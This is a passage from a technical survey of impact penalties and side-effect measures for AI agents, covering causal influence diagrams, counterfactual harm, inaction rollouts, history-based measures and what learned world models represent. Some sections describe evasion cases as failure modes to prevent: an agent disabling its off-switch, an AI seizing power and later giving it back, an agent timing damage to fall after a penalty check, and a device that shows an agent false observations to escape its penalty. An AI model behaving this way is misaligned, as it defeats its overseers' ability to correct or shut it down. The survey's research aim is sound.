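Carey's thesis analyses side effects with causal influence diagrams. In these graphs, nodes stand for the agent's decisions, its utility (here, its reward) and other variables, and arrows show which nodes influence which. In the office robot's diagram, one arrow runs from route to arrival time and another from arrival time to reward. A separate arrow runs from route to the vase.

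An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if influencing that variable helps it earn more reward. This is possible only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to the reward. The vase is not on such a path, so the robot has no incentive of this kind to break it. Carey therefore defines a broader *impact incentive*, which includes side effects. There is an impact incentive on a variable *W*, relative to a baseline policy π′, if every optimal policy π satisfies

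E[δ(*W*^π(ε), *W*^π′(ε))] > *c*

Here δ measures distance, *c* is a threshold and ε stands for the random inputs. The same ε appears on both sides, so this is a strict counterfactual. If π′ is to stand still and the best route goes through the vase, the robot has an impact incentive on the vase. A diagram allows such an incentive whenever the variable and the reward are both downstream of the decision.

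Adding an impact penalty changes the diagram, because the vase now affects the reward. As Carey points out, this gives the agent a new instrumental control incentive, so it tries to keep the vase close to its baseline state. The same incentive explains the interference in the sushi restaurant, where the penalty gave the agent a reason to control what happened to the dish. Carey also sees a use for this incentive in recommender systems. If political content creators are making users more extreme, a system with an impact penalty on users' opinions would have a reason to suppress that content.

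The main objection is that nobody can observe what a user's opinions would have been under the baseline policy. Carey replies by comparing the distributions of opinions under the two policies, which experiments can measure. But this replaces the strict counterfactual with a comparison of interventions, and that comparison gives no penalty for turning the table in the wind.

The results also depend on how someone draws the diagram. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows that leaving out an arrow can hide an incentive. Carey adds an example from Christiano, in which two diagrams of the same Q-learning program give different results. If the diagram represents the agent as maximising its real future reward, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the next state, but if it represents the agent as maximising its current estimate of that reward, the next state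 is only a side effect.

### Path-specific objectives

An impact penalty gives the agent a reason to control a variable. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, instead try to remove any such reason. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action, such as a person's political beliefs. A path-specific objective counts only the effects of an action that do not pass through the delicate part. The agent maximises

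*U*(*a*, *Z_ā*)

where *a* is its action and *Z_ā* is the value the delicate variable would have had under a default action *ā*. The agent plans as if it could not influence that variable.

In the paper's example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river to get the 10. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person would stay on the path whatever it did, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

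This protects people and objects only from being used as a means. The office robot gains nothing from the vase being broken, so treating the vase as delicate would not change its route. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may still affect the delicate state as a side effect. Their method is therefore safe only if that state is also *stable*, meaning actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it.

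Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in a simulated recommender system, where users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. The objectives slowed the change in users' preferences without making the recommendations meaningfully less accurate. But even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat, so removing the incentive to change them could not prevent all change. Farquhar and colleagues think it may be reasonable to assume that political preferences are stable, since they already withstand competing pressures, but regard proving this as an open problem.

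Experiments generally cannot measure these path-specific effects over more than one step either. The designer can estimate *Z_ā* by simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how the variable normally changes, or freezing the variable at its current value. Freezing resembles the starting-state baseline but does not encourage interference, because the agent loses nothing when the real variable departs from its frozen value.

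### Counterfactual harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure how much worse off an action leaves someone than a default action would have. Leaving out background conditions, the harm of taking action *a* and getting outcome *y* is

*h*(*a*, *y*) = E[max(0, *U*(*y′*) − *U*(*y*)) | *a*, *y*]

where *U* is the person's utility and *y′* is the outcome the default action would have produced with the same random inputs. The agent then maximises *U* − λ*h*. This resembles an impact penalty that counts only losses, but the losses are the person's and not the agent's.

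In their main example, half of all patients survive a disease without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Below, "benefit" is the probability that a patient survives only because of the treatment, and "harm" is the probability that a patient dies only because of it.

| | Survival | Benefit | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
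| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

An agent that considers only survival rates is indifferent between the treatments, but an agent with any positive λ prefers treatment 1. Richens and colleagues also applied the measure to a dosing model for the drug aripiprazole, and found that a lower dose could reduce expected harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the treatment effect.

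#### Pre-emption

Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, so by the simple comparison Alice did no harm. By the same comparison, a robot does no harm if it breaks a vase just before a cat would have broken it.

Richens and colleagues respond with a path-specific version of harm. They keep Eve's behaviour as it actually was, so she steals nothing, and ask what would have happened if Alice had not stolen the clubs. Bob would still have them, so Alice harmed Bob. The same method works for the two robots that back each other up. Suppose each breaks five of the ten vases. If one robot had done nothing and the other had still broken only its five, five vases would be broken instead of ten. Each robot is therefore responsible for five vases rather than none.

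But it isn't always right to hold other people's behaviour fixed. In one case, Alice steals a dollar from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing two. In another, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who cannot rescue him, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. Although the two cases have the same causal model, Richens and colleagues judge that Alice harms Bob in the theft but not, in the relevant sense, in the shooting. They get both answers by holding Eve's behaviour fixed in the theft and letting it change in the shooting.

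*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) proposes a rival definition, on which an action is harmful if it causes an outcome worse than some default level of utility. According to Richens and colleagues, these critics also objected that the path-specific account does not explain when to use a path-specific comparison. Richens and colleagues answer that whoever asks about harm has to supply the paths, just as they supply the default action. The designer of an impact penalty therefore has to make a moral judgement that the causal model does not contain.

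Richens and colleagues argue that the rival definition leads us to blame people too readily. In their example, an officer does not try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had tried, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. Under the rival definition, we can hold the second sharpshooter's inaction fixed while imagining the rescue, and so conclude that the officer harmed the soldier, even though the soldier would have died either way.

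#### What trials cannot show

A clinical trial shows how many patients survive with and without a treatment, but not which of the treated patients who died would have lived without it. Richens and colleagues suggest using an upper limit on harm when the causal model is unknown. In the example, that limit is the smaller of the probability of surviving untreated and the probability of dying when treated. The limit is 0.2 for both treatments, so an agent using it would again be indifferent between them.

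*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) brings a similar penalty into reinforcement learning. It subtracts β times the *harm rate*, the probability that an action leaves an individual worse off than a reference action would. Calculating the harm rate requires assuming a correlation between the same individual's outcomes under the two actions. Suppose an action raises the average outcome by 1, and outcomes under both actions have a standard deviation of 1. The harm rate is then about 24% if the correlation is 0 and about 1% if it is 0.9. No amount of data on actual outcomes can show which correlation is right, so Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of them.

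An outside observer has a similar problem working out how much harm an AI *expects* to cause. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that the AI's behaviour bounds this amount but does not determine it exactly.

#### Whether the distinction should guide decisions

Other researchers object to using counterfactual harm even where it can be calculated. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023) warns that when the outcome is death, a policy based on counterfactual harm will generally let more people die than one based on survival rates. Suppose a third treatment cures 85% of patients and kills 15%. It saves five more patients in every hundred than treatment 1, but its harm is 0.075. With λ = 1 it scores 0.775, against 0.8 for treatment 1, so the agent chooses treatment 1, even though more patients die. Their *Rejoinder to "Perspectives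 on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) argues that the two approaches lead to equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings.

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, show that comparing treatments in pairs can also produce a circular ranking. They imagine three options for treating tuberculosis and rank the possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

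| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths, 6 for the rest |

Suppose a doctor switches to a new option whenever it helps at least as many patients as it harms. However the outcomes are correlated, the doctor moves from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak antibiotics. But at least two thirds of patients do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics, so the doctor then returns to no treatment. If outcomes are scored by rank, all three options average 3.5.

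The circle arises partly because the rule ignores how much each patient gains or loses, and partly because each new treatment becomes the default for the next comparison. If the doctor measured every option's harm against the same default, each option would have a single score, and ranking by that score could not lead in a circle.

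## Timelines: delayed effects and the order of events

Most impact penalties compare snapshots of the world, however the designer defines "what would have happened". A snapshot can leave out what is about to happen and what happened before. A falling vase may look the same in a photograph as one hanging from a thread. A folder looks the same whether an agent deleted the old drafts with their owner's permission or without it.

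An agent with a good enough model can predict later effects. If the state includes the speed of the falling vase, the agent can work out when the vase will break. But predicting the future doesn't reveal whether the owner gave permission. Two different histories can end in identical files, so the files alone don't show which one took place.

### Inaction rollouts

Krakovna and colleagues deal with delayed effects by running the agent's model forward. When the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact immediately afterwards, so comparing that state with the baseline reveals no damage. Later comparisons under the stepwise baseline don't reveal it either, because by the time the vase breaks, the earlier action is part of the baseline. The agent therefore compares two inaction rollouts, one from the state its action led to, in which the vase breaks, and one from the state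 a no-op would have led to, in which it doesn't.

To turn a rollout into a number, they take some *V*, such as the reachability of a state or the attainable utility of a goal, and average it over the rollout:

RV(*s*) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵏ *V*(*sₖ*)

Here *sₖ* is the state after *k* further steps of inaction, and the sum starts at *k* = 0 with *s* itself. The weights (1 − γ)γᵏ add up to 1, so the rollout value RV is a weighted average in which each step counts less than the one before. The penalty then compares the two states' rollout values instead of their *V* values. In a deterministic environment, the agent can calculate RV without simulating the whole rollout each time, because RV(*s*) = (1 − γ)*V*(*s*) + γRV(*s₁*).

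#### The discount for delay

The numbers in this example are not from the paper. Let *V* be 1 while the agent can still keep the vase whole and 0 once it is broken. If the agent leaves the vase alone, it stays whole permanently and RV is 1. If the agent sets it up to break in *n* steps, RV is 1 − γⁿ, so the penalty is γⁿ.

| Steps until the vase breaks | Penalty, γ = 0.9 | Penalty, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
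| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| 200 | almost 0 | 0.13 |

With γ = 0.9, the penalty for a vase that breaks in 20 steps is about 15% of the penalty for one that breaks in 2. The agent gets no further penalty when the vase breaks, because by then the breakage is part of the baseline. Suppose a robot gains 2 points by putting the vase on a belt, and β is 10. If the belt takes 2 steps to break the vase, the penalty is 8.1 and the robot leaves the vase where it is, but if it takes 20 steps, the penalty is only 1.2 and the robot puts the vase on the belt.

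Some discount for delay is reasonable, since predictions about the distant future are less reliable and a slow accident gives people time to step in. But people can step in only if they know about the danger, and the discount is the same whether or not anyone could notice it. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the penalty for delayed harm decline over about ten times as many steps, but it also reduces the penalty for brief harm. If an action immediately puts a lift out of service for five steps, and *V* is 1 whenever the lift is working, the penalty is 1 − γ⁵, which is 0.41 with γ = 0.9 and 0.05 with γ = 0.99.

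Averaging also loses much of the order of events. Suppose a backup generator would have worked for the next seven steps and then failed for good, but an agent's action makes it fail for those seven steps and work from then on. If *V* is 1 when the generator is working and 0 otherwise, the two rollouts differ at every step. Yet with γ = 0.9 their rollout values are 0.52 and 0.48, so the penalty is only 0.04, even if someone needs the power during the first seven steps. Krakovna and colleagues' rollout version of unreachability avoids this problem because it compares the two rollouts at each step before averaging.

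#### Stopping halfway through a plan

An inaction rollout assumes that the agent acts once and then stops. Lindner and colleagues object that this prevents the agent from taking the rest of its plan into account. In the rollout, for example, an agent that jumps cannot prepare for its landing. They suggest developing other rollout policies, such as the agent's current policy.

The drawback of a rollout of the agent's own policy is that it leaves out the risk in plans that are safe only if the agent finishes them. For example, an agent that juggles bombs skilfully has little impact until someone switches it off and the bombs explode. An inaction rollout would include that explosion.

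But an inaction rollout can also penalise an agent for an accident that never happens. Suppose a car keeps its speed unless the agent brakes, and a pedestrian is crossing at a red light ahead. When the agent accelerates, the car hits the pedestrian in the rollout, so the agent is penalised for a collision. Braking afterwards prevents the collision but does not cancel the penalty, just as closing the front door did not cancel the penalty for the vase in the wind.

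### When to check for damage

Turner and colleagues checked a single later moment. Their planning agents predicted what they could attain if they took an action and then waited until step 9, and compared this with what they could attain if they did nothing until then.

Attainable utility already looks ahead, but the wait still matters because attainable utility assumes that the agent will pursue the auxiliary goal as well as it can. In the paper's example, an agent is shut down unless it disables the off-switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary goal is to stay on. Doing nothing for one step barely lowers the agent's attainable utility, since it could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore only 1 in a one-step comparison, but 1/(1 − γ) in a comparison with shutdown itself, which is 250 at the discount factor γ = 0.996 used in the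 paper's experiments. The agents that learned without a model failed the off-switch test because they made only the one-step comparison.

Krakovna and colleagues remark that a check at one moment is simple to compute but misses whatever happens later. The next table compares four ways of checking, using invented events. Each entry is the penalty if the agent does nothing after its action. *V* is 1 while the vase is whole or the lift is working.

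| What the action leads to | Checked at once | Checked when the task ends, at step 5 | Checked at step 9 | Rollout value, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vase breaks at step 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 |
| The lift is out of service from step 3 to step 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| The vase breaks at step 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |

With a single check, an agent can avoid the whole penalty by timing the damage to happen after the check or end before it. With the rollout value, delaying the damage reduces the penalty by less, and never quite to zero.

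A fixed end date can also change *when* an agent acts. In one gridworld used to test Turner's first version of attainable utility preservation, a dog walked across the agent's route. Stopping in the dog's path would have caused a collision in the rollout, so the agent held back until near the end of its plan, when stopping there no longer carried a penalty. The delay did no harm here, but an agent could postpone a harmful action for the same reason.

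Suppose a laboratory asks an AI to find a cure for cancer with as few side effects as possible. If the penalty for side effects covers everything that follows, the AI has a reason to keep the cure secret, because curing millions of people would change the world greatly. If the penalty ends once the AI has found the cure, that reason disappears, but the AI could also build a device that does damage the next day without being penalised. No end date would exclude the cured patients from the penalty and still count the device's damage, because both come after the task.

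### Measures defined on histories

Rollouts let an impact measure account for what happens after a given state. To account for how that state came about, the measure must also depend on the past.

Turner's first version of attainable utility preservation, from 2018, did not use world states at all. The agent chose actions and received observations, and each auxiliary goal was a function *u* that gave a sequence of actions and observations a score between 0 and 1. In theory, the set 𝒰 contained every such function that a computer could calculate. The penalty for one action in a plan was

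Σ 2^(−ℓ(*u*)) · |E[*Q_u*(*h*_inaction)] − E[*Q_u*(*h*_action)]|

with the sum running over all *u* in 𝒰. The length of *u* as a program is ℓ(*u*), so simple goals count for more. *Q_u* is the best expected score on *u* that the agent could achieve over a fixed number of further steps. In *h*_action, the agent follows its plan up to and including the action and then waits until the plan would have ended. In *h*_inaction, it stops just before the action and waits for the rest of the plan. If the plan is to open a door, cross the room and sit down, the penalty for crossing the room compares "open, cross, wait" with "open, wait, wait".

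A function of this kind can depend on the order of events. For example, *u* can give 1 to a sequence in which the owner agrees and then the files disappear, and 0 to one in which the files disappear first, even if both end in the same state. The designer also does not have to describe the world in terms of vases, files or atoms.

However, Turner's penalty used only part of this freedom. *Q_u* scored what happened after the plan ended and used the earlier history only to predict it. If the agent deleted files without permission during the plan, no goal would score the deletion itself. The missing permission would affect the penalty only if it changed what the agent could achieve later, for instance because the angry owner might switch the agent off.

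A history also contains only what the agent observes, and Turner acknowledged that this leaves a loophole. The agent could build a device that detects which goal it is pursuing and shows it observations that keep its attainable utility for that goal unchanged, then pursue its real task without restraint. In the gridworld tests, Turner instead used goals about the state of the board, and Turner and colleagues defined the published method on states.

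### Preferences over trajectories

Researchers often call a timeline, or a stretch of one, a trajectory. In *Consequentialism and corrigibility*, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes distinguishes preferences over future states from preferences that can also depend on what happens along the way. An agent with preferences over future states chooses an action based on what the world will be like afterwards, usually long afterwards.

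Suppose a customer in a restaurant pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then a cent to swap back, and keeps doing this all evening. If the customer cares only about which pizza they end up with, they are wasting money. Their behaviour makes sense only if their preference covers the whole evening, for example because they enjoy making the waiter run to the kitchen.

Byrnes is concerned with corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off. "The humans will remain in control" describes a timeline, whereas "the humans will end up in control" describes a final state, which an AI could bring about by seizing power now and giving it back later. An impact penalty on the final state has the same weakness, since it would be zero for a temporary takeover that left everything as it was. Byrnes notes that an agent that cares about the world in both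 the year 3000 and the year 4000 still has preferences purely over future states, so adding a few more dates doesn't create a preference about the whole course of events.

Byrnes proposed an AI that would score each plan on how well it achieves the goal and on how well it fits the concept "the humans will remain in control", then combine the two scores. One commenter pointed out that earlier formal work on corrigibility had already used rewards or utilities defined on histories. Another argued that the proposal was too vague to assess and asked for a mathematical version in a toy environment. Byrnes replied that nobody knows how to formalise such concepts, though people use similar ones all the time, such as "going to the football game". Byrnes meant the proposal to answer the claim that such an approach *cannot* work, and has since become somewhat more sceptical of the approach.

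#### What a reward on states cannot express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that no reward that depends only on the current state and action, or on a single transition, can express certain tasks. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state records only the agent's position. Each of the four policies that keep to one direction is acceptable, but no such reward makes these four better than all other policies.

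Enlarging the state may be enough to fix this. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes later work that resolves a counterexample from Abel and colleagues this way. On the grid, the designer could add the agent's last move to the state and reward the agent for repeating it. Similarly, if the state recorded whether the owner had agreed to a deletion, the designer could penalise forbidden deletions without penalising permitted ones.

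In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. Since shutdown ends a trajectory, this training is meant to leave the agent with no reason to resist it. A score for the final state cannot express this rule unless the state records how long the trajectory has lasted.

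Functions on histories are so expressive that, whatever an agent does, some function gives the highest score to exactly that behaviour. Saying that an agent has preferences over trajectories therefore doesn't narrow down what it might do, and the designer still has to choose the function. Abel and colleagues also doubt that general rewards on histories are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows so fast with their length. With ten possible actions, there are ten billion action sequences of length ten.

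### Why judging reversibility requires forgetting

A commenter on Byrnes's post questioned the distinction between states and trajectories, because states contain records. In a world with a logbook that lists every event, a preference about the past can be expressed as a preference about the logbook's future contents. Byrnes answered that the agent will tamper with the logbook if it can, and that if the logbook is perfect, the preference is really about histories and the logbook is only an implementation detail.

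More generally, any measure on histories becomes a measure on states if the state contains the full history. But including the full history makes reachability useless for comparing actions. The argument below follows from the definitions and does not come from a published source.

A history only gets longer, so "no history ever repeats", as *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) puts it. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the same point about states built from histories. A robot that crosses the office, touches nothing and walks back is in a new state, because its history now includes the walk. The possible histories therefore form a tree in which each action leads to a separate branch and the branches never rejoin.

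Suppose the robot acts three times in a deterministic office, and can wait, go left or go right each time. If it goes right on its first move, it breaks the vase. There are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 possible histories, counting the empty one, and 13 of them begin with each of the three actions. If the robot waits first, it can still reach the 13 histories that begin with waiting. If it moves first, it can reach none of those 13. With undiscounted reachability and a no-op baseline, the penalties for the first action are:

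| First action | Histories lost from the baseline | Relative reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 |
| Go left, vase intact | 13 | 13/40 = 0.325 |
| Go right, vase broken | 13 | 13/40 = 0.325 |

Every action except the no-op gets the same penalty. Discounting changes the size of the penalty, but both moves still get the same one. Inaction rollouts don't change this either, because each rollout stays on its own branch. Breaking a vase reduces the number of states the office can be in, but the robot can still wait, go left or go right, so the branch with the broken vase has as many histories as the branch with the intact vase.

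Attainable utility has the same problem if each auxiliary goal assigns a random score to every history. The two branches contain equally many histories, so the best score on one is no more likely to be high than the best on the other. A goal such as "the vase is whole at the end" still works, but only because the designer has made the goal, instead of the state, ignore the differences between histories that end with a whole vase.

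To judge whether a change is reversible, a designer has to treat some different histories as the same state. *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (2009) describes a map from histories to states that keeps what is relevant to predicting the future, including future rewards. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* explains that an agent with too few distinctions between histories may be unable to represent the best policy, while one with too many learns slowly. To predict whether a car will stop, for example, an agent may need the car's speed but not its colour.

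These tests check whether information is useful for prediction and reward, and information about permission could fail them. Whether the owner agreed to a deletion may not affect what the files will be like tomorrow, so a map chosen for prediction could discard that information unless the designer deliberately kept it.

Keeping even one permanent fact in the state affects reachability. Suppose an agent can delete and restore each of several files, and the state also records whether it has ever deleted one without permission. Before any such breach, the agent can reach every combination of files, with or without a breach on record. Afterwards, it can reach only the half of the states that record a breach. Undiscounted relative reachability therefore gives a penalty of 0.5, even after the agent has restored the file. If the state has a separate permanent record for each of several rules, breaking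 each further rule adds half as much to the penalty as breaking the one before, just as each further broken vase did.

A designer can avoid this by using two representations. Reachability can depend on the files alone, so that deleting a file and restoring it carries no lasting penalty. A separate term can penalise deletion without permission by checking the trace, which is the record of the agent's tool calls and their results. The designer can then set the size of that penalty directly, rather than have it depend on how many states the breach makes unreachable. A test of a language-model agent might also use the trace to score whether the agent had permission.

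## What reinforcement learning agents represent, and what a penalty can detect

In the gridworlds, the designer chose the representation by listing the states. Agents that learn from images, or in worlds with too many states to list, have to develop their own representations. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a world model, meaning whatever in an agent predicts the results of its actions, needs to reproduce only the properties of reality that matter for its purpose. If that purpose is to earn the task reward, the model may leave out the vase.

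Suppose the office robot is two steps from a goal worth 1, with γ = 0.99, and its reward doesn't depend on the vase. The table shows the correct values of four quantities that a network might learn to predict.

| Quantity | Vase intact | Vase broken |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the task | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Best next move | forward | forward |
| Picture of the office | a vase | shards |
| Value of the goal "the vase is whole" | 1 | 0 |

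A network that learns only the task's value and the best move can treat the two offices as the same, but one that learns either of the other quantities has to distinguish them.

### Tables and model-free networks

A tabular agent has separate rows for the two offices if the designer included the vase in the state. The task values in the two rows may be identical, but a penalty based on reachability can still distinguish the rows.

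A model-free agent learns values or a policy without learning to predict the next state. In larger environments it uses a neural network instead of a table. The network converts each observation into internal activations, then converts those into values or moves. Training does not reward the network for keeping information about the vase, but it does not force the network to discard that information either, so some may remain because the vase is in the image. A penalty on differences between activations would then respond to the vase by accident, with a strength that nobody chose.

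#### Plans for pushing boxes

Model-free networks can represent events many steps ahead when those events affect the reward. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, in which it must push four boxes onto four targets on an 8 by 8 board. A bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent's network had three layers, each with 32 activations per square, and performed three rounds of computation before every move.

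The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it, and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes that received the board itself, and together their predictions traced connected routes from boxes to targets. The plans improved when the researchers gave the agent extra computation by making it wait for five moves.

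To test whether the plans guided the agent's behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then altered the agent's activations to represent the short route as one it would never use and the long route as the one it would start on. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route, compared with a control in which the alterations came from random probes.

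| Layer altered | Agent's own route | Control | Box's route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

A designer could use such probes to predict which boxes an agent will move. But every box in Sokoban matters to the reward, so the experiment does not show whether the network would also represent an object that doesn't, such as a vase. Another limitation is that the probes predict what the agent will do, whereas an inaction baseline requires predicting what would happen if the agent did nothing. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a second type of network and a second game, but they leave open whether agents generally learn to plan.

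### Models that reconstruct observations

A model-based agent learns to predict the consequences of its actions. *Learning State Representations via Retracing in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that many methods train an encoder, which compresses each observation into a code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the observation from the code. The Dreamer agents learn their world models largely this way. For the decoder to rebuild a picture of the office accurately, the code has to record whether the vase is whole, even if the reward does not depend on it.

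Reconstruction weighs objects by how much of the picture they fill, which is a drawback for an impact penalty. A vase that covers four pixels makes up about 0.1% of a 64-by-64-pixel image, so the model loses little accuracy by leaving it out. A change in the lighting may alter the code far more than breaking the vase would.

Averaging can also hide damage. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) explains that a model trained to minimise squared error tends to predict the mean of the possible next states. Suppose a gentle push leaves a vase in the middle of a table, while a hard push sends it off the left or right edge with equal probability. The vase's mean position is the middle of the table after either push, so a penalty calculated from the mean would be the same for both.

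The paper proves that a planner with access only to the mean future cannot avoid an irreversible outcome, which it defines as one that prevents the agent from ever reaching its goal. Breaking a vase does not count if the robot's route stays open, so even a planner that avoids irreversible outcomes in this sense may still break the vase.

### Models that predict only reward, value and policy

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a model-based agent from the AI company DeepMind. MuZero has three connected functions. The first turns past observations into a hidden state, from which the agent does not have to reconstruct those observations. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The third predicts the value and the policy from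 a hidden state. The agent searches through possible futures by applying the second function repeatedly.

During training, MuZero predicts rewards, values and policies five steps ahead and adjusts all three functions to make these predictions more accurate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the transition model has no training target of its own. Schrittwieser and colleagues say that the hidden state does not have to match the environment's true state or contain enough information to reconstruct the observation.

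A MuZero-style robot could therefore give the office the same hidden state, *z*, whether the vase is intact or broken, and still predict its rewards perfectly. Any sensible deviation measure gives *d*(*z*; *z*) = 0, so a penalty on hidden states would be zero for breaking the vase. An attainable utility penalty would also miss the breakage if its auxiliary goals are functions of *z*.

#### Value equivalence

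Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise. For a policy π and a function *v* that assigns a value to each state, they calculate

𝒯_π[*v*](*s*) = E[*r*(*s*, *a*) + γ*v*(*s′*)]

where π chooses the action *a* and the model supplies the reward and the next state *s′*. Two models are *value equivalent*, with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions, if this calculation gives the same result for every policy and function in the sets.

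A faulty model in which the vase survives every collision gives the same results as the true model if *v* depends only on the robot's position. Adding a single goal, represented by a function that is 1 when the vase is whole and 0 when it is broken, is enough to expose the error, because for a collision that earns no immediate reward, the true model gives 0 and the faulty model gives 0.99.

As the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models remain value equivalent to the true one, until only the true model is left. For example, the transition probabilities in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions contain 1,900 free numbers. If the policies are varied enough to cover every action, Grimm and colleagues' upper limit on how many remain undetermined is 2,000 − 100*k* for *k* independent value functions. The limit is still 1,900 with one function and falls to zero with 20.

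#### What MuZero keeps in practice

MuZero may keep more information in its representation than its training objective requires, and designers can encourage it to. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) added a decoder to MuZero and trained it on two board games and three Atari games. Agents with the decoder played the board games slightly better than agents without it, and results on the Atari games were mixed. *SkyNet* (2026) describes a later system, EfficientZero, which shapes its representation with additional training targets and learns from less experience than MuZero.

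Even a hidden state that includes the vase may not support a reliable penalty. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that MuZero's model is poor at evaluating policies it has not seen. MuZero can still plan with this model because its search favours actions for which the model is more accurate. An impact penalty cannot be limited to those actions, because it depends on predicting what would happen if the agent did nothing or pursued some auxiliary goal, and the agent may rarely have done either.

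### What a general agent has to represent

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) appears to support the opposite conclusion. It proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, even if its training was model-free.

The goals in the theorem are sequences of subgoals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, and choices between such sequences. The depth *n* is the largest number of subgoals in a sequence. The failure rate δ limits how far the agent falls short: for every goal up to depth *n*, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If *P* is the true probability that an action in some state leads to a particular next state, an observer can use the agent's choices to calculate an estimate *P̂* with

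|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof assumes a finite environment whose rules do not change, in which the agent has at least two actions, observes the full state and can reach every state from every other. It also assumes that the agent does not choose its actions at random.

#### Reading the model from the agent's choices

The observer extracts *P̂* by asking the agent to choose between two goals. Suppose a door opens on 30% of pushes and closes again each time. The first goal is for the door to open at most *r* times in ten pushes, and the second is for it to open more than *r* times. The agent's first action shows which goal it has chosen.

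When *r* is 2, the first goal has a 38% chance of success and the second 62%, so a perfect agent chooses the second. When *r* is 3, the first has a 65% chance, so the agent switches to it. From the switch at 3 out of 10, the observer can infer that the probability is around 0.3. Greater depth allows more pushes and a more precise estimate.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent always failed at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. This error fell as the agent learned to achieve deeper goals.

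*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) recovers a model from a model-free agent's Q-values instead. The agent controlled Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, and trained on only four goals, all about the position of the fingertip. The extracted model was accurate enough to train policies for new goals. However, the joint angles affect all four goals, while a vase that never touches the arm would not affect any of the Q-values.

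#### Why this does not contradict the point about MuZero

The theorem concerns agents that can achieve many goals, while the argument about MuZero concerns an agent with a single reward. Richens and colleagues' proof estimates each transition using goals that refer to it. An agent that is competent at goals about the vase must have learned what happens to the vase, but a robot trained only to cross the office has no such goals. Grimm and colleagues add value functions until only the true model remains, and the theorem's many goals play a similar role.

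The theorem also leaves out much of what an impact penalty needs to detect. It assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other, but no action restores a smashed vase. The extraction method depends on repetition, which is possible when the robot pushes the door ten times but not when it breaks a particular vase.

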